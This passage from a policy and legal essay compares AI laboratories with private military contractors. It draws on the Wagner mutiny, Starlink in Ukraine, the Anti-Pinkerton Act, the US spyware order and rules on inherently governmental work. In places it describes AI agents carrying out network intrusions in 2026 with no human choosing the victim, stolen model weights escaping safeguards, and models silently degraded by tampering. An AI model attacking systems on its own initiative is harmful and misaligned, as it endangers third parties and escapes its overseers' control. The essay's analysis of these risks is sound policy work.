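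Later UN work has broadened the subject without producing a binding rule. In 2022 the UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries examined how victims of mercenaries and military companies could obtain justice and compensation. In June 2024 Secretary-General António Guterres warned the Security Council about "so-called cyber-mercenaries". The Paris Peace Forum traces the UN's wider interest to talks on cyberspace security in March 2024. The working group's 2025 report dealt with "proxy actors", including contractors who operate drones, according to JURIST's *UN experts warn of growing use of ‘proxy actors’ in both war* (2025). The group's next report will cover the technology these firms use. Citizen Lab's *Submission to the UN Working Group on the Use of Mercenaries* (2026) calls states' reliance on private companies for digital operations a significant obstacle to compliance with human rights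 law.

An opinion article in Fair Observer describes a US presidential memorandum of August 12, 2026, that lets vetted companies carry out some cyber operations under federal supervision. Aparac's recommendation would rule out this programme.

### The two kinds of firm compared

#### People and copies

To grow, an armed contractor must recruit, vet, train and pay more guards, whereas an AI firm can run as many copies of a trained model as the available hardware allows. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in AISI's hardest test, a thousand attempts would cost about as much as one guard could earn in a year at the height of the Iraq war. Third parties therefore face many more possible attacks from an AI firm. They also face a risk of theft that has no real equivalent among armed contractors. Someone who copies a model's weights gets the capability without the firm's safeguards, and the firm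 may not notice because it still has its own copy.

Because a model can be copied, a client can buy more capacity quickly. Testing one copy is also informative about every other copy with the same weights and settings, whereas vetting one guard reveals nothing about the next. But the copies also share their flaws. While a client can send a bad guard home and keep the rest of the team, it may have to stop using all the copies at once if it finds a hidden fault in its model.

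#### Visible and remote work

The Montreux good practices call for marked vehicles and for guards whom people can identify, from a distance where the mission allows. They also let the "territorial state", the country where the firm works, license the firm or refuse it. An AI system can break into a network from another continent, through servers in several countries, and the country where the damage occurs may not know that any firm was involved. Third parties then get no warning and can't tell which government to complain to. For example, Transluce could not trace the attempts on Canada's national archives with confidence.

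A client may welcome the secrecy and avoids contractor deaths, but it risks being blamed for attacks it did not order. If Ledgate works for the command and also attacks a foreign bank on its own account, the bank's government may reasonably assume that the command ordered the attack. Remote work also leaves less scope for physical violence. A firm that could only reach computers could not have carried out the Nisour Square shootings, although an attack on a hospital or power grid can also kill people.

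#### Customers

Avant found that purchasing gave the US government much of its influence over armed contractors, because firms behaved well to keep a very good customer. The largest AI laboratories sell to businesses and consumers around the world, and their Pentagon contracts are useful but not essential to their survival. Losing such a contract would hurt a laboratory much less than losing State Department work hurt Blackwater, so the government has less power over the laboratory. This independence somewhat benefits third parties, because a laboratory can refuse a request it considers abusive without risking its survival, unlike a start-up that sells hacking tools only to the military.

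Laws, however, are likely to constrain a frontier laboratory more than an armed contractor. Avant observed that armed contractors had little capital and no commitment to a territory, so a firm that disliked one country's rules could move abroad or dissolve and re-form under another name. A frontier laboratory cannot easily do either because it depends on data centres, chip supplies and a large payroll. This weakens the comparison with South Africa, which lost track of its firms when they left. A government that excluded a laboratory from contracts could still regulate it. Small cyber firms and spyware vendors are closer to Avant's description, and exclusion might well push them towards worse customers.

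#### Control after delivery

Singer's *Corporate Warriors* emphasises that armed contractors sell the services of war rather than goods such as tanks and aircraft. Their guards leave when the contract ends, whereas a tank maker can stop supplying parts but cannot take back a tank it has sold. An AI model hosted on its maker's computers combines features of both. The client builds its work around the model as it would around equipment, but the maker can update it overnight, narrow what it will do, or cut off access. Anthropic and the Pentagon have gone to court over this kind of control.

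An AI firm that can cut off a client's access is more dangerous to that client than a tank maker, or than a guard company the client could replace within weeks. This power usually benefits third parties, since the firm can withdraw a tool from a client that abuses it, but only if the firm learns of the abuse. Government contracts often require the supplier to retain no data, which leaves companies badly placed to police the government's use, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. If the client runs its own copy on its own hardware, the maker can no longer cut off access, even to protect third parties.

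#### Refusing an order

Some South Korean commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024. Forethought thinks they probably prevented a greater catastrophe, and worries that replacing officials and soldiers with AI systems would remove this check. A private guard can also refuse orders and, unlike a soldier on duty, can resign.

A model refuses or obeys according to how its developer trained it, and the same training applies to every copy. A fully obedient model is convenient for a client with lawful aims, but it endangers anyone an unlawful order would harm, which is why people who write about AI-enabled coups fear such models. Training the model to refuse some orders gives third parties some protection, but the company's policy then replaces the consciences of many individual people. An elected government can fairly ask who gave the company that role. Forethought favours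 more work on "law-following AI", which would obey the law when its instructions conflict with it. Supporters of this approach still have to settle which laws the model should follow and how it should judge whether an act would break them. Trained refusals are also imperfect, as OpenAI's own test of Astra showed.

Employees of AI firms can still refuse to do work they oppose. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. But employees can only object to uses they know about, and classification hides most uses from them. Forethought adds that the need for many people's cooperation has restrained companies as well as governments. An AI firm that automates its own work will need fewer willing employees to do something most of its staff would oppose.

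#### Who answers for the harm

After the Nisour Square shootings, investigators could ask which guard fired which shot. When an AI model causes harm, responsibility may lie with the developer, the company that built the surrounding software, the official who set the goal, or the engineer who turned off a safeguard. The Montreux Document is of limited help. It restates the law under which managers may be liable for crimes by personnel under their effective control, but "personnel" means people, and a model does not commit crimes for which its managers could be held liable.

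Third parties are worse off as a result, though by less than the contrast suggests, given how long the Blackwater prosecution took and how it ended. If a state's own staff run the model, the state's responsibility is clearer than with armed contractors, because its officials carried out the operation themselves and it cannot blame an undisciplined guard. If an AI firm runs the model, the most useful of the Montreux good practices is corporate criminal responsibility, because it lets prosecutors charge the firm, in some legal systems without first finding a guilty individual. AI agents also tend to leave detailed records, so investigators could reconstruct an intrusion better than a shooting if the contract required someone to keep the logs.

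### The Wagner mutiny

In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a Russian armed contractor, turned its force on its client, the Russian state. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman made rich by state catering contracts, had financed Wagner since 2014. It fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, although Russian law prohibits mercenary activity. It recruited prisoners for the full-scale war in Ukraine, and in late 2022 US officials estimated that it had about 50,000 people there, about 40,000 of them convicts. The Russian state supplied heavy weapons and money. President Putin later said the state had paid Wagner about 86 billion roubles, or roughly $1 billion, in the year to May 2023.

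Prigozhin spent months accusing the Defence Ministry of withholding ammunition from his men. In June the ministry ordered volunteer formations to sign contracts with it by July 1, which would have ended his independent command. He refused. On June 23 he accused the ministry of attacking Wagner's camps, and by the next morning his men had taken over the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, from which Russia was directing much of the war. Another column drove towards Moscow and shot down several Russian aircraft. That evening Prigozhin accepted a deal that the president of Belarus had negotiated, and the column turned back, by his account about 200 kilometres from the capital. The ministry collected Wagner's heavy weapons over the following weeks. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on August 23.

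Wagner relied on the Russian state for money, ammunition and tolerance of its illegal status. Under Avant's theory, such an important customer should have had a great deal of influence over the firm, and for years the Kremlin apparently did. But the same dependence gave Prigozhin a reason to revolt when the defense ministry tried to absorb Wagner, because losing the firm would have left him with little. He still had thousands of armed men when he learned of the plan. A government that intends to drop a dangerous contractor should first make sure the firm can no longer harm it.

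### Starlink over Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by SpaceX, is mainly a commercial product. SpaceX activated it in Ukraine at a Ukrainian minister's request in February 2022, days after Russia invaded. The Ukrainian army came to depend on it to communicate and control drones. SpaceX donated some of the service and foreign governments paid for more, but the Pentagon did not announce a contract for Starlink in Ukraine until June 2023.

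In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, and the drones lost their connection. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally claimed that Musk, who controls SpaceX, had told engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. He acknowledged refusing an urgent Ukrainian request to activate it, saying he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown around Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, also in September 2022. SpaceX disputed the report, and the claim remains contested.

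Musk's refusal disrupted a military operation even though SpaceX attacked nobody. Ukraine had no comparable service to use instead. Whether the refusal protected third parties depends on one's view of the war. Musk feared that the attack could provoke a nuclear response, while Ukrainian officials replied that the ships spared by his refusal later fired missiles at their cities. The Pentagon's contract gave SpaceX's service a firmer legal basis, but a contract cannot force a supplier to act within the hour.

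### Which case an AI laboratory resembles

An AI laboratory has much more in common with SpaceX than with Wagner. It sells mostly to ordinary customers, could survive losing a government contract, and can refuse a service that the client has come to need. It also lacks the armed followers needed to seize a headquarters. Excluding it would give its managers a grievance but no obvious reason to revolt. The first risk a government should plan for is the one Ukraine faced with SpaceX, that a supplier will refuse a service the government needs. The remedies are fairly ordinary: a second supplier, a local copy of the model, and agreed notice before any change.

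A small firm that runs cyber operations for one military client is closer to Wagner, and belongs with Singer's provider firms. It has a usable weapon and could go out of business if the client left. It is still unlikely to mutiny, and would more plausibly sell its tools and its knowledge of the client's networks to someone else.

A laboratory with an offensive AI model can cut off a client's service, as SpaceX could with Starlink in Ukraine, but it can also find a flaw in a ministry's network and exploit it, which a Starlink terminal cannot do. The client may already have let the model inside the network. Wagner's leader, Prigozhin, needed thousands of men to follow him in public, whereas a handful of laboratory employees with access to an unrestricted model could start an intrusion.

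In both cases, a person also made a decision, whereas in most of the 2026 intrusions by AI agents, no manager had chosen the victim. Neither dependence on a client nor fear of prosecution would have deterred those agents, so the government has to rely on the firm's technical controls.

Finally, the Russian and Ukrainian governments quickly knew something was wrong, because Russia had a column on the motorway and Ukraine's drones had stopped. A model could keep working while its answers became slightly worse or slightly slanted after an update or tampering. A second supplier would not help a client that had not noticed the change. To detect it, the client would have to test the version it is actually running, and repeat the test after every update.

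## Barring a firm for what it sells to others

A client can test the model it is running, but it learns little from the test about what the supplier does for other customers. Two American rules limit federal agencies' dealings with suppliers based on that other business. The Anti-Pinkerton Act of 1893 bars agencies from contracting with firms that hire out quasi-military armed forces. Executive Order 14093, which President Biden signed in March 2023, restricts agencies' use of commercial spyware, partly on the basis of what a vendor's other customers have done with it. Neither rule was written for AI, and both have been weaker in practice than their wording suggests.

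### Homestead and the Act of 1893

In the summer of 1892, the managers of a Carnegie steel mill at Homestead, Pennsylvania, brought in 300 armed men from the Pinkerton Detective Agency during a strike. As the men approached the mill by barge on the Monongahela River, they and the strikers on the banks began shooting at each other. Some people died and many more were injured. According to *United States ex rel. Weinberger v. Equifax* (1977), the Fifth Circuit appeals court decision that now governs the Anti-Pinkerton Act, Congress wanted to stop employers from using the Pinkertons as a private army but concluded that it had no power to do so and left the matter to the states.

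Congress controlled the government's own spending, and Representative O'Neill of Missouri proposed a two-part amendment. The first part would have stopped the government from hiring the Pinkerton agency or any similar one. The second would have barred government contracts with any company that used Pinkertons or other armed guards, so a steelmaker in Carnegie's position could have lost its federal work. The Senate found the second part too broad, and the negotiators dropped it. The first passed in reworded form in an 1892 spending bill, and Congress made it permanent the following year.

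The single-sentence Anti-Pinkerton Act bars any "individual employed by the Pinkerton Detective Agency, or similar organization" from working for the federal government or the District of Columbia. The Act does not define "similar", and its application has since depended on how that word is interpreted.

### When a licence was enough to exclude a firm

For decades the Act was interpreted by the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency that also rules on contract disputes. Successive Comptrollers General read the Act as covering every detective agency, regardless of the work the government wanted done. They also judged a firm by what its charter and licence allowed it to do, so their decisions are the closest American procurement law has come to barring firms for holding a capability.

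In 1975 the Navy laid off civil service guards at Newport, Rhode Island, and replaced them with guards from Progressive Security Agency under a contract worth about $314,000. The company's president certified that it was not a detective agency, and it seemed to do only guard work. But its charter also allowed it to investigate, it held a Massachusetts detective licence, and it advertised under "Detective Agencies" in the Boston telephone directory. GAO concluded in *Progressive Security Agency, Inc* (1976) that the Navy should cancel the contract. A few months later the Navy asked GAO to reconsider. In *Contract for Guard Services at Naval Installation Violated the Anti-Pinkerton Act* (1977), GAO affirmed its ruling but accepted that it was too late to cancel, and added that the company could compete again if its president gave up his detective licence.

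The 1976 decision also addressed some evasions that would recur under an AI rule. Bidders' own certificates had failed to prevent violations, so GAO told agencies to require each firm's charter and a statement of its licences before awarding a contract. A firm could not become eligible by promising to do no detective work during the contract, because it would still have the legal power to do it. The Act did not cover subcontracts, however, because the government is not a party to them.

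This rule excluded a guard company for detective work that it apparently never did, and critics of bans on possession usually object to this kind of result. But the rule was easy to apply, because a contracting officer could read a company's charter and licence in an afternoon. No comparable document records what an AI firm's models can do.

### How Equifax shrank the category

David Weinberger, a lawyer who had once applied for a civil service job, sued the credit-reporting company Equifax, which sometimes gathered information on applicants for federal agencies. He argued that Equifax was a "similar organization" because its staff used detectives' methods. The Fifth Circuit held that the comparison had to be with the Pinkerton agency as it existed in 1892. If the comparison were with the modern company, the judges pointed out, the Act would forbid the government to hire babysitters once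 Pinkerton began to offer babysitting. The judges read the debates as objecting to the old agency because it offered "quasi-military armed forces for hire". O'Neill had insisted that nobody objected to legitimate detective work.

The Fifth Circuit declined to narrow the Act further by limiting it to labour disputes, as the trial judge had. A firm that hires out quasi-military forces is barred even when there is no strike and the agency wants something else from it.

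In June 1978 the Comptroller General told agencies in a letter (57 Comp. Gen. 524) that he would follow the decision. He noted that the court had not defined a quasi-military armed force, and he declined to define one himself. He did say that a guard company would not qualify merely because its guards carried weapons or because it also did detective work. He also wrote that the Act had "outlived the circumstances which produced it".

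GAO then had to apply the phrase to contractors in the Iraq war. In 2006 the Army wanted contractors to haul cargo through Iraq with at least three armed escort vehicles for every ten trucks, and to guard the Victory Base Complex, where they would man perimeter towers and "repel and control" any unlawful or destructive activity directed at the base. Brian Scott, who said he could do the work if the Army removed what he regarded as combat, protested that these were quasi-military forces. He proposed that the term cover any private contractor hired to engage in "offensive or defensive combat", or to be ready for it. GAO's *Brian X. Scott* (2006) rejected the protest because no statute or regulation contained his definition and the work resembled that of bank guards. The guards could defend themselves, but they had to call for military help if attacked and could take no part in offensive operations.

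GAO's reasoning has a gap that matters for AI. Both sides agreed that the question was whether the Army's solicitations required quasi-military forces, so GAO examined the work the Army was buying. But the Act bars firms based on what they offer to any customer. A company that fought for a foreign government and guarded convoys for the Army would have passed GAO's inquiry, even though the Act would have barred it under the Fifth Circuit's narrower reading.

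### The promise not to offer such forces

The rewritten provision in *FAR Overhaul* no longer mentions Pinkerton, but it keeps the bar and still applies it regardless of the work the agency wants done. It does not specify what happens if a firm starts to offer quasi-military armed forces after it has won a contract. The General Services Administration (GSA) had a clause for that, with wording that dates from 1999 and appears in GSA's *Prohibition Regarding "Quasi-Military Armed Forces"* (2026). Under the clause, the contractor promises not to offer such forces, in the sense used in *Equifax*, while the contract lasts. GSA's *Contract clauses* (2026) required the clause only in contracts for guards, so a software company would not have signed it.

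GSA is removing the clause. Its rewritten acquisition regulation, described by Koses (2026) in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, marks the clause number "[Reserved]" and omits the instruction to use the clause. GSA's contracting officers could adopt the change from July 16, 2026, and apparently had to from October 19, although formal rulemaking is still to come. The statutory bar remains, but agencies no longer get the contractual promise that accompanied it.

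That loss makes the rule slightly harder to enforce, and it was already hard. Weinberger could not challenge the government's use of Equifax directly, because his only interest was every citizen's interest in seeing the law obeyed. He could sue under the False Claims Act, which lets private people pursue fraud against the government for a share of the proceeds. But Equifax had not lied to get the work, because nobody had asked it to declare that it was not a detective agency. If every bidder had to make such a declaration, a false one could support a lawsuit. Without that requirement, enforcement depends mostly on contracting officers and on rival bidders like Scott.

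### Could a seller of autonomous cyber attack be a "similar organization"?

Suppose that Ledgate, the invented firm with the claims summariser, starts hiring out its AI agents. A client names a target, and Ledgate's model breaks into the target's network and shuts it down without further human help. A competitor for the health agency's contract protests that the government may no longer buy anything from Ledgate. To succeed, the competitor would have to win each of several arguments.

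The Act refers to individuals employed by a similar organisation, and a model is not an individual. Ledgate could raise this, but it would help little, because GAO has applied the Act to firms as well as their staff since 1928. A better first objection is that the FAR provision is in the part on service contracts, which it defines as contracts that engage the contractor's time and effort to perform a task rather than supply an item. If the health agency is only buying a software licence, the provision may not apply. The competitor would then have to rely on the statute alone, where the word "employed" also fits services better than goods.

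Next, Ledgate must offer something *for hire*. The Pinkerton agency sent men, whereas a gunmaker who sold rifles to Carnegie would not have been a similar organisation. A firm that supplies a hacking tool for the client's staff to use is like the gunmaker, so the argument can succeed only against firms that carry out the attack themselves. Ledgate's service appears to qualify, since its system does the work on its own servers. Its lawyers would reply that the client typed in the goal and was merely using subscription software. Courts would have to decide, without guidance from the cases on the Act, how much of an attack the supplier must control before it is hiring out force.

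The word "forces" is a harder problem for the competitor. The debates of the 1890s were about men. O'Neill's draft referred to an "association of men as armed guards", and a Senate report described firms that supplied armed men during strikes. The competitor could answer that the Fifth Circuit looked for the feature that made the Pinkertons objectionable, which was organised private coercion available to anyone who could pay. On that reading, a thousand copies of an attacking agent are as much a force as 300 guards on a barge. This is a decent argument from purpose, but the court tied the meaning of "similar" to the Pinkerton agency as it was in 1892, and it faulted Weinberger for failing to allege that Equifax supplied even one armed guard. A judge who took that method seriously would probably reject the competitor's argument.

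If the judge went on, the competitor would have to show that Ledgate's agents are *armed*. It could point out that people speak of cyber weapons and that an attack on a hospital or a power station can kill. But an intrusion that only copies files looks much more like the detective work that O'Neill was happy to leave alone. The argument is therefore strongest where the firm offers effects operations, which manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems, and weak where it offers only access. In practice, the same agent can do both, and the client chooses which. This is a problem because the Act needs a standing description of the firm, and Ledgate would be armed only when a client chose effects operations.

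The 2006 decision helps the competitor on the "quasi-military" question, because GAO approved the guards on the ground that their work was defensive. It cited a Defense Department rule that forbade contractors to carry out "preemptive attacks, or any other types of attacks", and Ledgate's service is an attack from the outset. But GAO also refused to adopt Scott's definition, under which a firm hired for combat would count as quasi-military. If the competitor proposed a definition covering cyber attack, GAO would presumably reply that no statute or regulation contains that one either. GAO's closing summary was even narrower, and referred to firms offering quasi-military forces "as strikebreakers".

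It also matters who the client is. If Ledgate attacks only foreign servers, and only for the US military, it has little in common with an agency that fought American workers for a private employer. The closest match would be a cyber firm that wrecked a union's computers for an employer during a strike. The Act restricts only the government's own hiring, so it doesn't exempt a firm because its customer is the government. Still, a judge would find it strange to say that a company became illegal to hire because the Pentagon had hired it.

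The last obstacle is the severity of the penalty. If the competitor won, Ledgate would lose all its federal contracts. If Ledgate were a frontier laboratory, the whole government would lose one of its main suppliers of general-purpose AI because of a single sentence about detectives. Judges tend to avoid results like that, and they could use *Equifax* to do so. The competitor would also need proof of what Ledgate offers to clients who value secrecy, which would probably be harder to find than the evidence available to GAO in 1976, when it could consult the telephone directory.

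The argument fails the "for hire" requirement, if it has not already failed an earlier one, when the firm is a laboratory that only sells access to a capable model. A lawyer could credibly make the argument against an operator that destroys systems for private clients, but would probably lose. Congress will have to amend the Act if it wants the law to cover autonomous attack.

### What the spyware order looks at

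The spyware order comes much closer to the technology. It covers commercial software that lets its user get into a computer remotely, without consent, to take its contents, record through it or track its location. White House's *Executive Order 14093* (2023) forbids federal agencies to make "operational use" of such software if they determine, on credible information, that it poses significant risks of either of two kinds. One is a risk to the US government's own security, which may arise when

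- a foreign government or person has used or acquired the spyware to get into US government computers or those of government staff
- the vendor keeps, passes on or uses data from the spyware without authorisation
- the vendor has disclosed, or intends to disclose, non-public information about the government's activities
- a foreign government or person engaged in spying on the United States controls the vendor.

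The other is the risk of improper use abroad. It may arise when a foreign government or person has used the vendor's spyware to intimidate journalists, activists, dissidents or political figures, or to track an American without proper legal authority. It may also arise when the vendor supplies governments that the State Department's human rights reports credibly describe as systematically repressive. The misused spyware can be any of the vendor's products, so an agency can lose a tool it has used lawfully and without trouble because another customer misused a different one.

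None of these triggers is automatic. The White House fact sheet issued the same day as the order, *President Biden Signs Executive Order to Prohibit U.S. Government Use of Commercial* (2023), described a prohibition on spyware that foreign actors have misused to enable human rights abuses, but the order itself requires an agency to judge that the risk is significant. The agency must consider whether the vendor knew or should have known of the problem, and whether it has since cancelled the offending contracts or taken other steps. A vendor can thus repair its position, much as Progressive Security's president could by surrendering his licence.

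Before an agency uses commercial spyware, one of six senior officials, such as the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Homeland Security, must certify that it poses no significant risk of either kind. The agency then notifies the President's national security adviser and waits up to seven days. In extraordinary circumstances with no feasible alternative, any of the six can waive a prohibition for up to a year, but must inform the President within 72 hours. The order does not apply to testing, research, cybersecurity work or the development of countermeasures, so agencies can still pay a vendor whose product they may not use. Its procurement rules are also weaker than its ban on use, since they require an agency to consult the intelligence assessment and weigh the risks before buying but do not forbid the purchase.

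*Spy Games* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, also points out that the order does not cover spyware the government makes for itself and does not mention use by state or local governments. More surprisingly, every misuse trigger concerns foreigners, so if an American agency used a vendor's product against American journalists, that would not count against the vendor.

### Paragon

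The best-documented test of the order involves Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In 2024 its investigative arm signed a $2 million contract with the American subsidiary of Paragon Solutions, an Israeli-founded company. Paragon is known for Graphite, spyware that can get into a phone and read encrypted messages without the owner clicking on anything. The contract listed only a "fully configured proprietary solution" with hardware, maintenance and training, according to TRT World's *ICE now wields Israeli spyware that can hack any phone*. The Biden administration quickly suspended the work to check whether it complied with the order.

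While the contract was on hold, evidence of misuse accumulated. In early 2025 WhatsApp found that someone had used Graphite to target about 90 of its users in various countries, including journalists and activists. Researchers at Citizen Lab, and later Italian prosecutors, confirmed that some of the victims were Italian. Paragon said it ended its contract with Italy's intelligence agencies after the authorities declined its help in finding out whether they had used Graphite against a journalist. In late August 2025 the Trump administration lifted the hold.

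The order's wording allows that decision, and the same text produced opposite results under two presidents. In Paragon's favour, it had cut off a customer, and its purchase by an American private equity firm in late 2024 eased any worry about foreign control. But the new owner did not change what had happened in Italy, and the Italian contract would not explain targets elsewhere if other governments were responsible for them. An administration that wanted to keep the suspension had ample grounds to do so.

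It is unclear what ICE has used since then. On April 1, 2026, its acting director, Todd Lyons, told three members of Congress that he had approved "cutting-edge technological tools" to deal with traffickers' encrypted communications. NPR's *ICE acknowledges it is using powerful spyware* (2026) describes the letter as the first indication that ICE was using Graphite. But in May the Department of Homeland Security said that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner, and a procurement notice shows the contract closing on January 20, more than two months before the letter. NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026) reports that the department would not say whether ICE could still use Paragon's tools through a third party. CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware* reports that Senator Peters was still asking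 the agency to explain its purchase in July.

ICE has admitted to using commercial spyware, but the passages of the letter that NPR quotes name no product, and the public does not know for certain whose it is. The order still applies if the tool now comes through a reseller, because it covers anyone who resells, repackages or rebrands spyware. It also forbids an agency to have a third party use a prohibited product on its behalf. These provisions are good, but outsiders cannot check whether officials are following them, because the buying agency makes the finding about its own purchase and reports it within the executive branch, and the intelligence assessment behind the finding is classified.

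### Trade listings and the Pall Mall Process

The United States has also acted against spyware vendors through trade and financial measures. In 2021, the Commerce Department placed NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, on its Entity List, so American companies need a licence to export to it. The listing does not by itself stop federal agencies from buying NSO's products; the spyware order covers those purchases. Treasury sanctions blocked dealings with several people connected with Predator, another spyware product.

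Both measures are easy to reverse or work around. KUNR's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has lifted sanctions on three of the people linked to Predator. NSO has hired a close ally of the President as its chairman and is lobbying the administration. It also announced in late 2025 that American investors had acquired it, although the deal's current status is unclear. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the outlet, "We're starting to see erosion". NSO and Paragon have both attracted American buyers, and a listing that depends on a company being foreign encourages such sales. A rule on AI suppliers should therefore depend on what a company sells and to whom, and should still apply if its owner changes.

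Other governments have mostly relied on voluntary commitments. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024, and in April 2025 more than 20 states backed its Code of Practice for States. The code covers "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", a wider category than spyware that also includes hacking for hire and the trade in software flaws. A firm that hires out AI agents to break into networks would fit this category fairly easily. The code is written for governments that will keep buying such capabilities. Under it, they should do so accountably, precisely and with oversight, and should favour responsible vendors. The code is not binding and excludes no particular firm, so it is useful to someone drafting an AI rule mainly for its vocabulary.

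### Borrowing from the two rules

The Anti-Pinkerton Act shows that Congress can refuse all business with a kind of firm, without evidence of misconduct, and keep doing so for more than 130 years. But neither *Equifax* nor the 2006 decision found a firm that the Act covered, and GAO twice declined to define the forces it forbids. The spyware order has a shorter but more useful record. It stopped ICE's contract for at least eight months because of how other customers might use the spyware. However, the order came to depend on the goodwill of the officials applying it, and a president could revoke it by signing another order.

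If Ledgate sold its intrusion tools to a foreign interior ministry that used them on journalists, a rule like the spyware order could stop the military command from buying those tools, while an Anti-Pinkerton Act that covered cyber firms would bar Ledgate from every federal contract. The broader penalty does more to keep public money from a firm that arms repressive governments. But it also gives judges and officials a strong reason to decide that no actual firm fits the description, which may partly explain *Equifax*. Legislators who want the broader penalty should reserve it for narrowly defined, provable conduct, such as carrying out attacks for private clients, and apply the lesser penalty to other sales.

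The definition needs care in either case. Congress used one company as its example in 1892, and the law has been tied to that company ever since. The spyware order's phrase "end-to-end software suite" could become outdated in the same way. A laboratory could sell a model that finds and exploits flaws, leave the customer to add the software that directs it, and argue that it had not sold a complete suite. The order also omits tools that only destroy. A better rule for AI would cover any system that does most of the skilled work of entering or damaging a computer without consent, and would let a named body update the details.

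The order's misuse triggers would need changes before they could apply to general-purpose models, because they count misuse by any "foreign person". That test is sensible for a vendor with a few dozen government clients, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would meet it almost immediately. The rule should therefore depend explicitly, and almost entirely, on what the vendor knew and how it responded. A vendor would count as a risk if it knew, or should have known, that a customer was using its system to attack or persecute people, and failed to cut that customer off within a fixed time. This is a fair demand because a laboratory that hosts its own model can often see such misuse. Misuse by American agencies should count as well, at least where a court or an inspector general has found it.

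One of the security triggers, which makes a vendor suspect if it discloses non-public information about the government's activities, could do harm if it were copied into an AI rule. For spyware, the worry is leaks to foreign intelligence. But a laboratory that discovered an agency was using its model to track protesters, and told the press, would also trigger it. Drafters could keep the trigger and exempt disclosures to Congress, courts and inspectors general. Disclosures to the press would still be unprotected, which legislators may or may not want.

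To prevent evasion, it is worth copying the spyware order's wide definition of supplying, which includes reselling and rebranding, and its ban on using third parties, but not the Act's exclusion of subcontracts. Bidders should have to declare what they sell and to what kinds of customer, since a false declaration gives private litigants and rival bidders something to challenge. GAO found in 1976 that declarations alone were not enough, so an agency would also need other evidence, which here would be sales records and export licences rather than charters. Someone other than the buyer should decide whether a supplier is eligible and publish the result, even if some of the evidence has to stay secret. A waiver can last a year, as under the spyware order, but it should be reported to Congress as well as the President.

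Both rules eventually gave firms a way to regain eligibility. Progressive Security's president could hand in his licence, and a spyware vendor can cancel a contract with an abusive government. An AI firm barred for selling attacks could likewise stop selling them. If it were barred for possessing the capability, it would have to destroy or cripple its best model, and could not easily prove that it had kept no copy.

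## Work reserved to the state and the use of private firms in cyber operations

An AI firm can comply with a rule that reserves certain decisions and acts to government employees without weakening its best model. Ledgate, the invented AI firm, would keep its technology and its federal contracts. American law already applies such a rule to combat. The law on hacking is less settled, and in 2026 both the White House and a Senate committee moved to give private firms a larger role in hacking.

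### What only government employees may do

US law calls work reserved to the state an *inherently governmental function*. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 applies the term to any activity "so intimately related to the public interest as to mandate performance by Federal employees". This definition is nearly circular and gives contracting officers little guidance. *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011), a policy letter from the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the part of the White House budget office that oversees contracting, provides tests and examples. The Office inadvertently addressed the letter only to civilian agencies and corrected it in February 2012 to cover the defence department too, according to Justia's *Executive Office of the President February 13, 2012* (2012).

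Under one test, work is reserved to the state if by its nature it exercises sovereign power. Arresting someone does, so a contractor may not do it however closely an official supervises. Under the other test, work is reserved if a contractor's choice would commit the government to one course over another, unless the agency has already fixed the range of acceptable decisions and an official either approves the result or regularly oversees the work.

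The Office also expanded its list of examples to include all combat, and security operations in certain situations connected with combat or potential combat. About 30,000 people had sent in a form letter asking for much more, including all security functions, all intelligence activities and the repair of weapons systems. Some 240 others sent a different form letter, warning that the policy would scare managers away from useful contractors. The list also includes the direct conduct of criminal investigations and the direction and control of intelligence operations, both of which are relevant to hacking.

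Two other categories of work are less restricted than reserved work. When a task is "closely associated" with an inherently governmental function, the agency must give special consideration to using its own employees and must supervise any contractor more closely. When a function is "critical" to the agency's mission, the agency may hire contractors but must keep enough expert staff of its own to stay in control. The Office advises agencies to judge each activity within a function separately, since some may be reserved and others not. A cyber operation divides easily into such activities: picking the target, finding a flaw, getting in, staying hidden, deciding what to damage and giving the command.

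The Pentagon's manpower rules, Instruction 1100.22, are more specific about force, reserving for the state operations in which the planned use of destructive capabilities is part of the mission. Offensive cyber operations are among the examples listed. Contractors may still give technical advice and other support that involves no discretion. For instance, they can repair an armed drone but cannot fly it against an enemy. Because the rule depends on destruction, it gives much less guidance on a break-in that only copies files.

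Congress has set a clearer limit for missile defence. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, describes section 1654 of the fiscal year 2026 defence bill, which forbids the Secretary of Defense from buying missile interception as a subscription or pay-per-use service. The section classifies the decision to engage, including targeting and launch authorisation, as inherently governmental and allows only federal employees or members of the armed forces to make it. President Trump signed the bill on December 18, 2025, as Public Law 119-60, according to Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

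Toh reads the section as a rebuff to SpaceX and other companies that had proposed to own parts of the "Golden Dome" missile shield and license its use to the Pentagon. He complains that Congress did nothing comparable about surveillance and targeting software. Palantir, a data analysis company, owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the Army, which uses it to analyse satellite and drone imagery. A government officer may thus make the final decision based on analysis produced by a contractor's system. Still, the section is easier to apply than the 2011 policy letter because it specifies which decisions officials must make themselves.

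### The programme against cybercriminals

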